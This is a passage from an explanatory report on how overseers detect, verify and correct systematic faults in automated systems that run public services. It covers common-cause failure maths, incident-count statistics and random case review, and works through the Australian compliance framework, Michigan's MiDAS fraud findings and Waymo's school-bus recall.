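# Detecting and disclosing faults in AI systems that run public services

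## What has to happen for a fault to be found and corrected

Public services increasingly run on automated systems, such as programs that decide who receives a welfare payment and software that drives taxis. Some of these systems follow rules that people wrote, while others are artificial intelligence (AI) in today's sense and learned their behaviour from examples. The organisation that builds a system is its provider, and the one that runs it to deliver the service is its operator, although one company can be both. All the running copies of a system, whether cars or instances of a decision program, make up its fleet.

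Copies of an AI system share software, data and rules, so a fault in any of these, called a systematic fault, can make every copy fail in the same way under the same conditions. The operator or the provider, who would take the blame, usually holds the records that would reveal the fault, and the system itself writes many of them. Overseers (outside bodies that can question the operator, such as regulators and courts) therefore often depend on records from the party they are supposed to check.

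### From the first bad outcome to the repair

Several things have to happen for a fault to be corrected, mostly in this order. The fault produces a bad outcome, and somebody keeps a record of it. Someone notices that several such outcomes form a pattern. An overseer hears of the pattern and checks the operator's account of it. The public, including the people affected, learns what happened. Then the provider or operator repairs the system and remedies the harm already done.

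A hypothetical benefits agency has 40 local offices and 50,000 claimants. Its program reads wages from employers' monthly returns and stops the payments of anyone who earns too much. At the start of March, the agency installs an update that makes the program add any corrected wage figure to the original instead of replacing it, so the claimant appears to earn double. If employers correct the returns of one claimant in 250 each month, the agency wrongly stops 200 payments a month, or five per office.

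A caseworker may spot the doubled wage and enter the right figure before a payment stops. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and the evidence of it is lost unless the caseworker reports it. If a payment does stop, the system has caused harm, which makes the event an incident. How much anyone can learn from the incident depends on the event log, the system's stored record of its inputs, actions and internal state. If the log holds only the total income and not the two returns behind it, nobody can later work out what went wrong.

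Even when the log is complete, somebody has to examine it. Five odd cases among 1,250 claimants look like ordinary mix-ups, and each office may well blame the employers. The jump in March becomes clear only when someone combines the cases from all 40 offices and divides their number by the exposure, which here is the number of cases the program decided. Automated monitoring helps only partly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

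Suppose an analyst at headquarters finds the pattern. Her manager might file it as a problem with employers' data and not tell the regulator. Or the regulator might receive a letter that mentions one incident affecting 12 claimants. (Sidhu and colleagues note that whether a recurring fault counts as one incident or many is an open question.) By the end of July the fault has affected 1,000 claimants, but the regulator has no outside evidence, meaning evidence produced and held independently of the provider, the operator and the system. Claimants' own payslips would qualify, but the regulator doesn't have them, so it closes the file.

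The agency then fixes the program in August and tells nobody, so people who believed they had earned too much never ask for their money. The repair can also be incomplete. The agency may stop the doubling but leave 1,000 people unpaid, or it may pay everyone who complained while the program goes on doubling wages.

Affected people can sometimes skip several of these steps by going straight to an overseer. In an Australian case, both routes were used at almost the same time. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, job seekers who fail to meet certain obligations can lose their income support. The software that applied the framework was conventional automation, not AI. According to *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits*, in the magazine Information Age, a law of April 2022 required officials to use discretion before they cancelled a payment, but the system kept cancelling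 payments as soon as an officer recorded a failure to comply. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), employment department staff briefed the Ombudsman's office about possibly unlawful cancellations on 27 November 2024, more than two and a half years after the law changed. The Australian Council of Social Services, a welfare organisation, raised the same concern nine days later.

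### Random failures and systematic faults

Engineers use settled terms from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, to distinguish a part that breaks from a design that is wrong. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) reproduces and explains the standard's definitions. A random hardware failure results from wear or some other decay. Nobody can say when a given component will fail, but the failure rate across many components is fairly predictable. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove that cause.

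According to the notes to the standard, repair without modification usually leaves the cause of a systematic fault in place, so restarting a faulty copy or swapping it for another usually doesn't help. An engineer who knows the cause can trigger the failure on purpose, which makes a systematic fault easier to prove than a loose wire. Nobody can give an accurate rate for systematic failures, because it depends on how often the trigger occurs. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists typical triggers: a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition, wrong sensor readings, or incomplete data entry. In the benefits agency, the trigger is a corrected return.

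In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) objects to AI developers borrowing methods from hardware reliability, because software does not wear out. Those methods assume random breakdowns and do little to uncover design flaws.

Human caseworkers may well make more mistakes than an AI system, but different caseworkers make different mistakes. A second caseworker may therefore reveal an error when a claimant appeals or a supervisor gives two people the same file, whereas forty copies of one program would all give the same wrong answer. A single update can also introduce a fault into every copy overnight, much faster than a bad habit would spread among staff, though an update can correct every copy just as quickly. Waymo, the robotaxi company, faced a shared fault of this kind when its cars drove past stopped school buses.

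### The share of failures that backups cannot remove

When several components fail from one shared cause, engineers speak of a common cause failure. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, separates the root cause, which explains why an item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several did. "Same software" is on his list of coupling factors. The simplest and most widely used model splits the rate λ at which one copy fails into an independent part and a common part:

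$$\lambda = \lambda_I + \lambda_c, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda_c}{\lambda}$$

So β is the fraction of failures that strike all copies together. Now suppose that a device fails once in 1,000 requests (p = 0.001) and that an engineer adds backups of the same design, so that the service fails only if all m copies do. Splitting p in the same way gives, to a close approximation,

$$P(\text{all } m \text{ copies fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^m$$

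The second term shrinks with every copy. The first does not contain m at all.

| Copies | β = 0 | β = 5% | β = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With β at 5%, the first backup makes the service about twenty times safer and later ones add almost nothing. Rausand reports that the standard's checklist of about 40 questions gives values between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units of industrial safety systems and between 1% and 10% for sensors. These figures should not be applied to a decision program, because identical software that receives identical input has a β close to 100% for its systematic faults, which makes a backup worthless against them. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the model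 to software in digital control systems, starting with identifying which attributes the redundant programs share.

The copies in a fleet mostly do not back one another up, since each serves different people. When they don't, a shared cause of failure changes how the harm is spread over time but not the average amount. In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, an average of one vehicle fails per day whether or not the failures share a cause. If the vehicles fail independently, ten or more fail on the same day about once in nine million days. If every failure is shared, the whole fleet fails on an average of one day in 1,000, and no vehicle fails on the other days.

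The model allows a shared cause to hit every copy at once or not at all, a limitation that Rausand points out. Real faults rarely show up so clearly. He gives the more realistic example of gas detectors in a damp room, where the humidity threatens all of them but they may fail a long time apart. The benefits fault is similar. Every copy has it from the first of March, but it appears only where an employer has corrected a return. The cases are therefore sparse and scattered, and an overseer could easily mistake them for random error.

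One remedy is a backup of a different design, such as an AI model from another company. But laboratory results on language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, suggest that the backup may make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even after the analysis accounted for whether the same company had made both. Models that graded other models' answers also accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. *The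 Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, though some of the outcomes may have been in the training data.

How much of this agreement is excessive depends on the comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that two models that both fail on hard questions will agree more often than chance predicts, even if nothing else connects them. That is a fair objection to large claims about AI systems converging. But whatever the reason for the agreement, a second model that an operator bought to catch the first one's mistakes will not catch the hard cases that both get wrong. None of these tests involved a running public service, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested.

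### Who can demand an explanation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An agency that posts its error rates on a website is being transparent, but under this definition it has not yet given account to anyone, because no particular body has to read the rates or ask about them. The consequences can be fines, a ruined reputation or a minister's resignation, and they only have to be possible, so an actor can be held accountable without being punished.

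Different overseers can do different parts of this. A regulator enforces an industry's rules and, depending on the law, can demand information, fine a company or withdraw its licence. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, for example, a company that fails to hand over required information commits a criminal offence, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self-driving cars*.

An audit is a planned check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, whether or not anything has gone wrong. It can catch a fault before anyone complains, but only if the criteria cover that fault. An ombudsman investigates how public bodies treat people, often after a complaint. Ombudsmen and public audit offices can expose failings and suggest improvements, but Bovens observes that they usually cannot enforce them and rely on parliament to apply pressure. In the Australian case, Austaxpolicy's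 *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments* reported that the Ombudsman had found the cancellations unlawful. It was then up to the department to act, and it accepted every recommendation in its *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025). The department's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes government funding for compensation, focused on the people most likely to have lost out.

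Accident investigators look for the causes of something that has already happened, and the law often excludes questions of guilt from their work. Section 61 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, marked as not yet in force in that year's official text, creates inspectors to understand and reduce risk, and expressly not to establish blame or liability. They can compel people to provide information and attend interviews, and they can search premises. A court, by contrast, decides liability. It can order a party to disclose documents, declare a decision unlawful and award damages, but it has to wait for someone to bring a case, and it rules on the dispute in front of it, which may concern one claimant out of a thousand.

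Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States and concluded that reporting systems seldom serve both learning and accountability, because the two aims call for opposite designs. People speak less freely to a body that can fine them, which is the reason for the division of labour described above. A country that wants both candid reports and penalties may need separate channels, and would then have to pass evidence between them.

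### Why older software belongs in the evidence

Some of the best-documented faults in public services involved software that was not AI. The best-known cases are Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, and Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients. In both, one system affected a great many people, and the organisation behind it held most of the records. Regulators of AI systems today have the same difficulty obtaining evidence and checking operators' claims, so the older cases are good evidence on those problems. Because inquiries and courts have examined the cases in detail, they show what officials knew as well as what they said.

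The comparison is weaker on how to diagnose a fault. In the Australian benefits case, an official could in principle compare the program's rule with the statute and see that they differed, but a learned system has no such rule to read. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) states that safety methods based on design documents or code are poorly suited to learned components, and that these components often fail when the data they process in use drift away from their training data. A fault can then appear without a system update that would show when it began.

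Learned systems can still fail systematically. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) models an image detector's misses as random, with a fixed probability per image, although the detector always gives the same response to the same image. This is convenient when nobody can describe in advance which images the detector will miss, but it is risky because successive images of one scene resemble each other, and a detector that misses the first may well miss the next. Language models usually generate text partly by chance, so they may produce a different decision when the same case is run again. One rerun of a disputed case could settle the matter for the doubled wages, but it proves much less about a language model, so an overseer needs to see how the model behaved across many similar cases.

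## Finding a shared fault in incident counts and case samples

When a driverless car hits another car, somebody usually notices, so an overseer can count the crashes. A wrongly refused benefit looks like a correctly refused one, so nobody can count the errors until someone decides the cases again. Overseers therefore need ways to interpret incident counts and to sample decisions. Both involve comparing what they see with what chance alone would produce.

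### How many incidents chance alone produces

A count of incidents means little without the exposure behind it. In an invented city, driverless shuttles cover a million miles a month, and on average two passengers a month fall and hurt themselves. If the falls are independent and the risk is constant, the number in any month follows the Poisson distribution:

$$P(X = x) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^{x}}{x!}$$

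Here μ is the expected number. With μ = 2, the probability of seven or more falls in a month by chance is about 0.0045, or roughly one month in 18 years. An overseer who sees seven falls in May therefore has good reason to ask for the event logs. But if the fleet had doubled its mileage by May, the expected number would be four, and seven or more falls would occur in 11% of months.

An overseer can also estimate how many incidents it has not heard of by multiplying the rate of incidents it knows about by the total mileage. The American road-safety regulator reasoned in roughly this way from Waymo's mileage.

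False alarms become a problem when the overseer watches many categories of incident at once. Suppose it tracks 200 categories, each with two expected events a month, and investigates any category that reaches seven in a month. Chance alone then produces about 0.9 false alarms a month. Each takes staff time, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that high volumes of alerts already burden the people who sort through them. Raising the threshold to eight events would cut the false alarms to one every four or five months. But if the risk in one category doubled, that category would take an average of 20 months to reach the new threshold.

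### Adding up small excesses

A doubled risk mostly produces months that are slightly bad, and a rule that looks at one month at a time throws that information away. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps it. Each month the overseer adds the new count x to a running total S, subtracts a reference value k, and resets the total to zero if it would fall below zero:

$$S_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\; S_{\text{old}} + x - k), \qquad k = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\ln(\mu_1/\mu_0)}$$

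For detecting a rise from μ₀ = 2 to μ₁ = 4 events a month, k is 2/ln 2, or 2.885, the monthly count that would be equally likely at either rate. Higher counts are more likely at the doubled rate and raise S, while lower counts reduce it. Because of the reset, a long run of low counts before the fault appears cannot offset the high counts that follow.

In another invented run of shuttle data, four successive months bring 3, 4, 5 and 4 falls. S rises to 0.115, 1.230, 3.345 and then 4.460, passing an alarm threshold of 4. No single month is unusual at the customary 5% level. Even in the worst month, the probability of five or more falls is 5.3% when the overseer expects two.

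The overseer's choice of threshold determines how often false alarms occur. In this example, raising the threshold by one point roughly doubles the average wait for a false alarm but adds only about a month to the time needed to notice a real doubling. The table compares the rules, with rounded figures for the running sum.

| Alarm rule | False alarms in one category | False alarms across 200 categories | Average wait to notice a doubling |
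|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more events in a month | one in 18 years | 0.9 a month | 9 months |
| 8 or more events in a month | one in 76 years | one every 4 to 5 months | 20 months |
| Running sum above 4 | one in 7 years | 2.4 a month | 4 months |
| Running sum above 8 | about one in a century | about one every 6 months | 8 months |

With a threshold of 8, the running sum gives fewer false alarms than the rule of eight events a month and detects the doubling in less than half the time. A threshold of 4 would suit an overseer that watches a single category, but across 200 categories it would raise more alarms than the staff could handle.

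Real incidents are less independent than the Poisson distribution assumes. One icy week can cause a dozen falls, so false alarms will be more frequent than the table suggests. CUSUM also can't detect a fault that was present at launch, because it detects changes from a baseline and that fault is part of the baseline. The doubled wages in the benefits agency began with an update in March, so a running sum could catch them. If the agency had installed the program with that fault already in it, the monthly count would have been high but steady from the start, with no change to detect.

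### Incidents that nobody reports

All this assumes that the overseer hears of every incident. If passengers on the hypothetical shuttles report 30% of their falls, then when falls rise from two a month to seven, the overseer sees reports rise from an average of 0.6 a month to 2.1, which may not alarm anyone.

If every incident is reported, a month at the new rate has a 55% chance of reaching the alarm level of seven reports. If only 30% are reported, the overseer has to set the alarm level at four to keep false alarms about as rare, and a month at the new rate has only a 16% chance of reaching it.

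The ratio stays the same as long as people report the same share of incidents, since 2.1 is still 3.5 times 0.6. But if a newspaper story prompts passengers to report 60% of their falls instead of 30%, reports double even though the shuttles are as safe as before.

Counting near misses can help when there are few incidents. If the shuttles have ten near falls for every fall, the overseer expects 20 near falls a month, and a month with 40 would almost never happen by chance. This only helps if near falls and falls have the same causes, which somebody has to check. According to Sidhu and colleagues, mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but no widely adopted system does so for AI.

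### Comparing reports when nobody knows the exposure

Drug regulators have lived with this problem for decades. They receive reports of side effects from doctors and patients, but they often do not know how many people took the drug. One of their answers is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares the mix of reports about one product with the mix of reports about others:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

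For the product in question, a is the number of reports of the problem under study and b is the number of all other reports. For the comparison products, c and d are the corresponding numbers.

Suppose an ombudsman receives complaints about benefits software from several providers. Of 200 complaints about Program A, 30 (15%) concern payments that stopped without reason. Of 2,000 complaints about the other programs, 60 (3%) do. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 15% divided by 3%, or 5. A common screening rule in drug safety flags a ratio of at least 2 that is based on at least three reports and passes a simple significance test, so Program A would deserve a closer look. The ombudsman can calculate the ratio without knowing how many cases each program decided, and the ratio would not change if Program A's users were twice as likely to complain about every kind of problem.

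That last property is also a weakness. If Program A gets twice as bad in every respect, the ratio doesn't move either. It also doesn't reveal a fault common to all the programs, because complaints about that fault make up the same proportion of the comparison group. Many unrelated complaints can hide a real problem. If 400 people write in about Program A's unreadable letters, stopped payments fall to 30 of 600 complaints, or 5%, and the ratio drops to 1.7. A television report on stopped payments has the opposite effect, because it brings in more complaints about them. The ratio is therefore useful for deciding which logs to request first, but it cannot establish how often the fault occurs.

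### Borrowing from public health

Epidemiologists routinely work with reports that are late, incomplete and influenced by publicity. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to apply epidemiological methods to AI incidents. A rise in incident reports can mean that each use of a system has become riskier, that people use the system more, or that they report incidents more often. The proposed method estimates how many incident reports are still to come, divides the counts by a measure of exposure, and adjusts for media attention.

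The output is one of six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, persistently high without effective countermeasures, persistently high with effective countermeasures, and rare and mitigated. Health agencies also used phases during the COVID-19 pandemic when they could not trust exact case numbers. The phase can guide the choice of measures, such as early-warning monitoring at the start or audits later on.

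The method could be tested on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these mandatory reports with the AI Incident Database, which is public and relies largely on the media. The database held 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and reports came an average of 170 days after the event.

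The two records had very little in common. The monthly counts correlated at only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match, and shifting one series by up to six months in either direction produced no statistically significant correlation. When the researchers assigned each month a phase from each record, the phases agreed 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, came to 0.062. In more than half of the months the database had no incident at all, while California received at least one collision report every month. (The paper counts 85 months of overlap, but the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74. The count needs correcting, though a discrepancy of that kind seems unlikely to turn such a weak match into a strong one.)

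An overseer who relied on the news would therefore have learned almost nothing about when collisions rose or fell. The evidence on exposure is weaker than the paper suggests. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while the rate per million miles appeared to fall, which the paper interprets as evidence that growing use rather than growing risk explains the counts. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the rate may not have changed.

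Since the automated method failed on media reports alone, Abraham and colleagues recommend that a panel of experts declare the phases, with the statistics as one input. As a demonstration, they picked three turning points from the database: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's exit after an incident in October 2023. They assumed that safety rarely gets worse while a company's area of operation stays the same, reasoning that no profit-seeking company wants more dangerous cars. This assumption overlooks the systematic faults an overseer is looking for, such as a bad update that makes every car in the fleet more dangerous without anyone wanting it. They concede that their expert reasoning identifies changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk.

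### Faults that disappear into an average

Even complete reports and exact exposure figures can hide a fault that affects few people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program decides 10,000 cases a month and gets 2% of them wrong. An update then raises the error rate to 20% for claimants with two employers, who make up 1% of the cases. The overall rate becomes

$$0.99 \times 2\% + 0.01 \times 20\% = 2.18\%$$

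Someone who knew the outcome of all 10,000 cases would count about 200 errors before the update and about 218 after it. The monthly count ordinarily varies by about 14 errors either way, so an increase of 18 would not stand out. Among the 100 claimants with two employers, however, errors rise from two to 20, too large an increase to attribute to chance.

Breaking the figures down by region, type of case and software version solves this problem, but it brings back the false alarms because every breakdown adds categories to watch. An overseer does well to choose in advance the groups in which a failure would do the most harm, give those the most sensitive thresholds, and require stronger evidence before raising an alarm about the rest.

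A fault can block every emergency call and barely change a phone network's total traffic. On 18 September 2025, a firewall upgrade at Optus, an Australian telephone company, stopped hundreds of emergency calls from getting through in several parts of the country. The failure, which did not involve AI, lasted about half a day. Ordinary calls still worked, and Optus learned of the problem from customers, not from its own alarms. If, for illustration, one call in 2,000 is an emergency call, losing all of them lowers the share of completed calls by 0.05 percentage points, a drop that a monitor of total traffic will miss.

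A monitor for missing events would do much better. If a region normally connects five emergency calls an hour, again an invented figure, the Poisson formula gives a 0.7% chance of an hour with none, and a chance of about one in 22,000 of two such hours in a row. An operator could run this check separately for each region without knowing anything about firewalls. A benefits agency could do the same with successful appeals, or with payments to a small group of claimants, where a sudden stop may be the only sign of trouble.

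### Deciding cases again at random

A caller knows when an emergency call fails, but wrong decisions about benefits often go unnoticed or unreported. The claimant may believe the decision letter, miss it, or lack the energy to appeal, and someone who wrongly receives money has little reason to complain. Complaints and appeals therefore come from an unrepresentative minority. To find the error rate, an overseer has to draw cases at random and have people decide them again.

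The sample has to come from all decisions, including approvals and cases that nobody disputed. The reviewers should not see the program's answer, since it may sway them. They should work from the original documents and the law, because a reviewer who starts from the program's own income figure will repeat any error in it. It also helps to have two reviewers check some cases separately, because their disagreements show how much of the apparent error rate comes from the reviewing.

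How large must the sample be? Suppose the reviewers of an invented agency find no errors in 300 random cases. The true error rate need not be zero. If it is p, the chance of drawing n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the largest p that still leaves this chance at 5% is, for small p,

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An overseer who finds no errors in 300 cases can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a calculation statisticians call the rule of three. An agency that makes 50,000 decisions a month could still be getting up to 500 of them wrong.

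The wage-doubling fault at the hypothetical benefits agency affected one claimant in 250. A random sample of 300 would have a 70% chance of containing at least one such case, and a sample of about 750 would raise that to 95%. Reviewers might still mistake a single case for a clerical error. A sample of 300 also contains only about three claimants from a group that makes up 1% of the cases, which is too few to show that the group is unaffected. The overseer can draw extra cases from the small group and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. The 1% upper limit on the error rate after 300 clean cases assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only 80%, the limit rises to 1.25%.

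### What Michigan found when it reopened its fraud cases

Michigan decided tens of thousands of cases again after its unemployment agency had used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse people of fraud automatically. MiDAS followed decision rules that the agency had written. *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When wages reported by an employer did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the system made a default finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant stated that the mistake was unintentional. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment, and the agency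 could take it from tax refunds and wages.

Under one of the rules, the agency averaged the wages that employers reported for a quarter over all the weeks in it. A hypothetical claimant might earn $1,000 a week for six weeks, lose her job and claim benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, her $6,000 becomes about $462 a week, so she appears to have hidden earnings in each of the seven weeks when she had none.

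The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the cases. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those. An investigator had become involved in the other 22,589 after the computer flagged them, and the agency reversed 44% of those. In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%.

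These rates are extraordinary, but a reversal did not necessarily mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not due but had not intended to commit fraud. Where the original finding relied on averaged wages, the agency reversed it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Employers often did not, so some reversals reflect missing evidence. The review also covered only findings of fraud, so it could not show how much fraud MiDAS had missed.

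The gap between 85% and 44% is an unreliable measure of the value of a human check, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random and the boundary between the groups is uncertain. In the court case, the agency's witness attributed the findings against one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, to an examiner. But the court noted that "batch", which marks an automatic step, appeared next to each change of status, and that the changes happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

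Human involvement also did little to correct faults in the decision rules, since staff used the same rules as the computer. An interim report on the cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals. Of these, 72% were due to the averaging of wages, a practice that the federal labour department later disallowed. Thousands of wrong findings with one cause point to a systematic fault, in this case one that staff and the computer shared.

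The agency's earlier figures show how much the result depends on which cases are reviewed. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reported that the agency had reviewed 22,427 findings by the end of 2016 and cleared 20,965 of them, or 93%. That batch was large but not a random sample, and applying its 93% to all the fraud findings would have given a figure far above the eventual 70%.

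Appeals were even less representative. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported the state auditor's finding that judges had upheld the agency in only 8% of appeals about alleged misrepresentation, compared with 21% of other appeals. In the remaining 92%, they had reversed, modified or dismissed the case or sent it back. This suggested a serious problem, but it could not yield an overall error rate, because only 4,955 fraud findings from the period, about 7% of the total, went through an appeal. If judges had overturned 92% of those and every other finding had been sound, the overall error rate would have been below 7%. But the unappealed findings could also have been nearly all wrong, and the appeals gave no way to tell. Many claimants who did not appeal had not chosen to accept the finding. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan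 noted that, because of faulty notices, many first heard of it after the appeal deadline had passed.

The auditor's report also included the backlog of unemployment appeals, which peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17. Someone could have tracked this number as it grew. A backlog is a poor measure of error because it mixes all kinds of appeals and depends on how fast judges work, but this one was reason enough to review some of the case files.

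MiDAS issued automatic fraud findings for almost two years, but a small sample of files would have been enough to reveal the fault. If 85% of its findings were wrong from the start, a random sample of 20 would have had a more than 99.9% chance of containing at least 11 wrong ones. To recognize them, reviewers would have had to ask for weekly wages and evidence of intent instead of applying the agency's own rules.

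## Evidence from outside the operator: the Waymo school-bus case

When Waymo's robotaxis began to drive past stopped school buses in 2025, some of the best evidence came from cameras that school districts had on their buses. In the Michigan case, by contrast, the agency's own files proved its fraud findings wrong. Waymo's driving software is AI, unlike MiDAS. The company is both provider and operator, owns every car in the fleet, and holds the event logs.

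### An update that made cars drive on

American drivers generally have to wait for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the driver's side. Waymo's cars did not always wait, and the company later explained why to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software has a feature that keeps cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

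The feature was older than the release, and Waymo reported that it had not caused this behaviour before. The fault came from combining the feature with the new predictions, so engineers who tested the predictions in isolation could easily have missed it. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September.

The first event that Waymo later traced to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had folded in its stop arm. Waymo's own monitoring detected this, and no police officer or school district issued a ticket.

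On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street beside a stopped bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to students getting off. Waymo said the car slowed, while the regulator said it stopped, so they may have been describing two separate events. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the television station WXIA-TV aired a video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus in Atlanta that September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one failure report from the media and none from the manufacturer.

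### What the regulator inferred from one video

NHTSA knew of one case, but Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were adding about two million a week. From this mileage and its discussions with Waymo, the agency concluded that earlier incidents of the same kind were highly likely. A camera rarely points at the right bus stop at the right moment, so one video suggests that other passes went unrecorded.

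The number of other cases depends on how long the fault had existed. If Waymo is right that the August release caused it, cars had driven widely with the fault for only a week or two before the Atlanta event, and most of the 100 million miles were irrelevant. But cars may have passed buses for other reasons before that. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six cases that the city's schools had recorded since May, three months before the release. The agency's other starting figure, a fleet of 2,000 vehicles, was much too low, since the recall covered 3,067.

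Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses with extended stop arms. On 30 October, an internal safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software no longer prioritises clearing the way over remaining stopped for a school bus.

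By its own account, Waymo's monitoring worked, but the company gave that account in December, when it already knew which events had turned out to matter. NHTSA evidently wanted to test the account, because in a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo how the company had first learned of each incident. If Waymo failed to answer fully, it could face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

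### The school district's count

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. The district therefore did not have to rely on chance footage. Its lawyers wrote to Waymo on 20 November 2025 that the company's cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the school year began, an average of 1.5 times a week. In one recording, a car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

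According to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Waymo gave assurances in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. Five of the 19 violations came after that letter. On Waymo's timetable, installation began that day and took another 12 days, so some of the cars involved may still have had the old software. The district concluded that the updates weren't working and demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road during the hours when children travel to and from school, but Waymo refused.

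The district's letter gave the regulator specific cases to ask about. Four days later, an NHTSA official wrote to Waymo about the 19 cases, asking whether the company had stopped driving at those hours and whether it had developed a suitable fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* reports that the district published its videos on 1 December, after a twentieth citation. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall the next day. Publicity may have hastened the decision, but the federal investigation was also under way, and the order of events doesn't show how much either contributed. Every affected car had already had the new software for more than three weeks when Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, so the filing didn't fix any cars, but it did put the cause and the dates on the public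 record.

### Why Waymo counted 12 and the district 19

In the filing, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. The district had counted 19 violations three weeks earlier. The figures measure different things, as the table shows.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Citations that Waymo linked to the August release | 12 |
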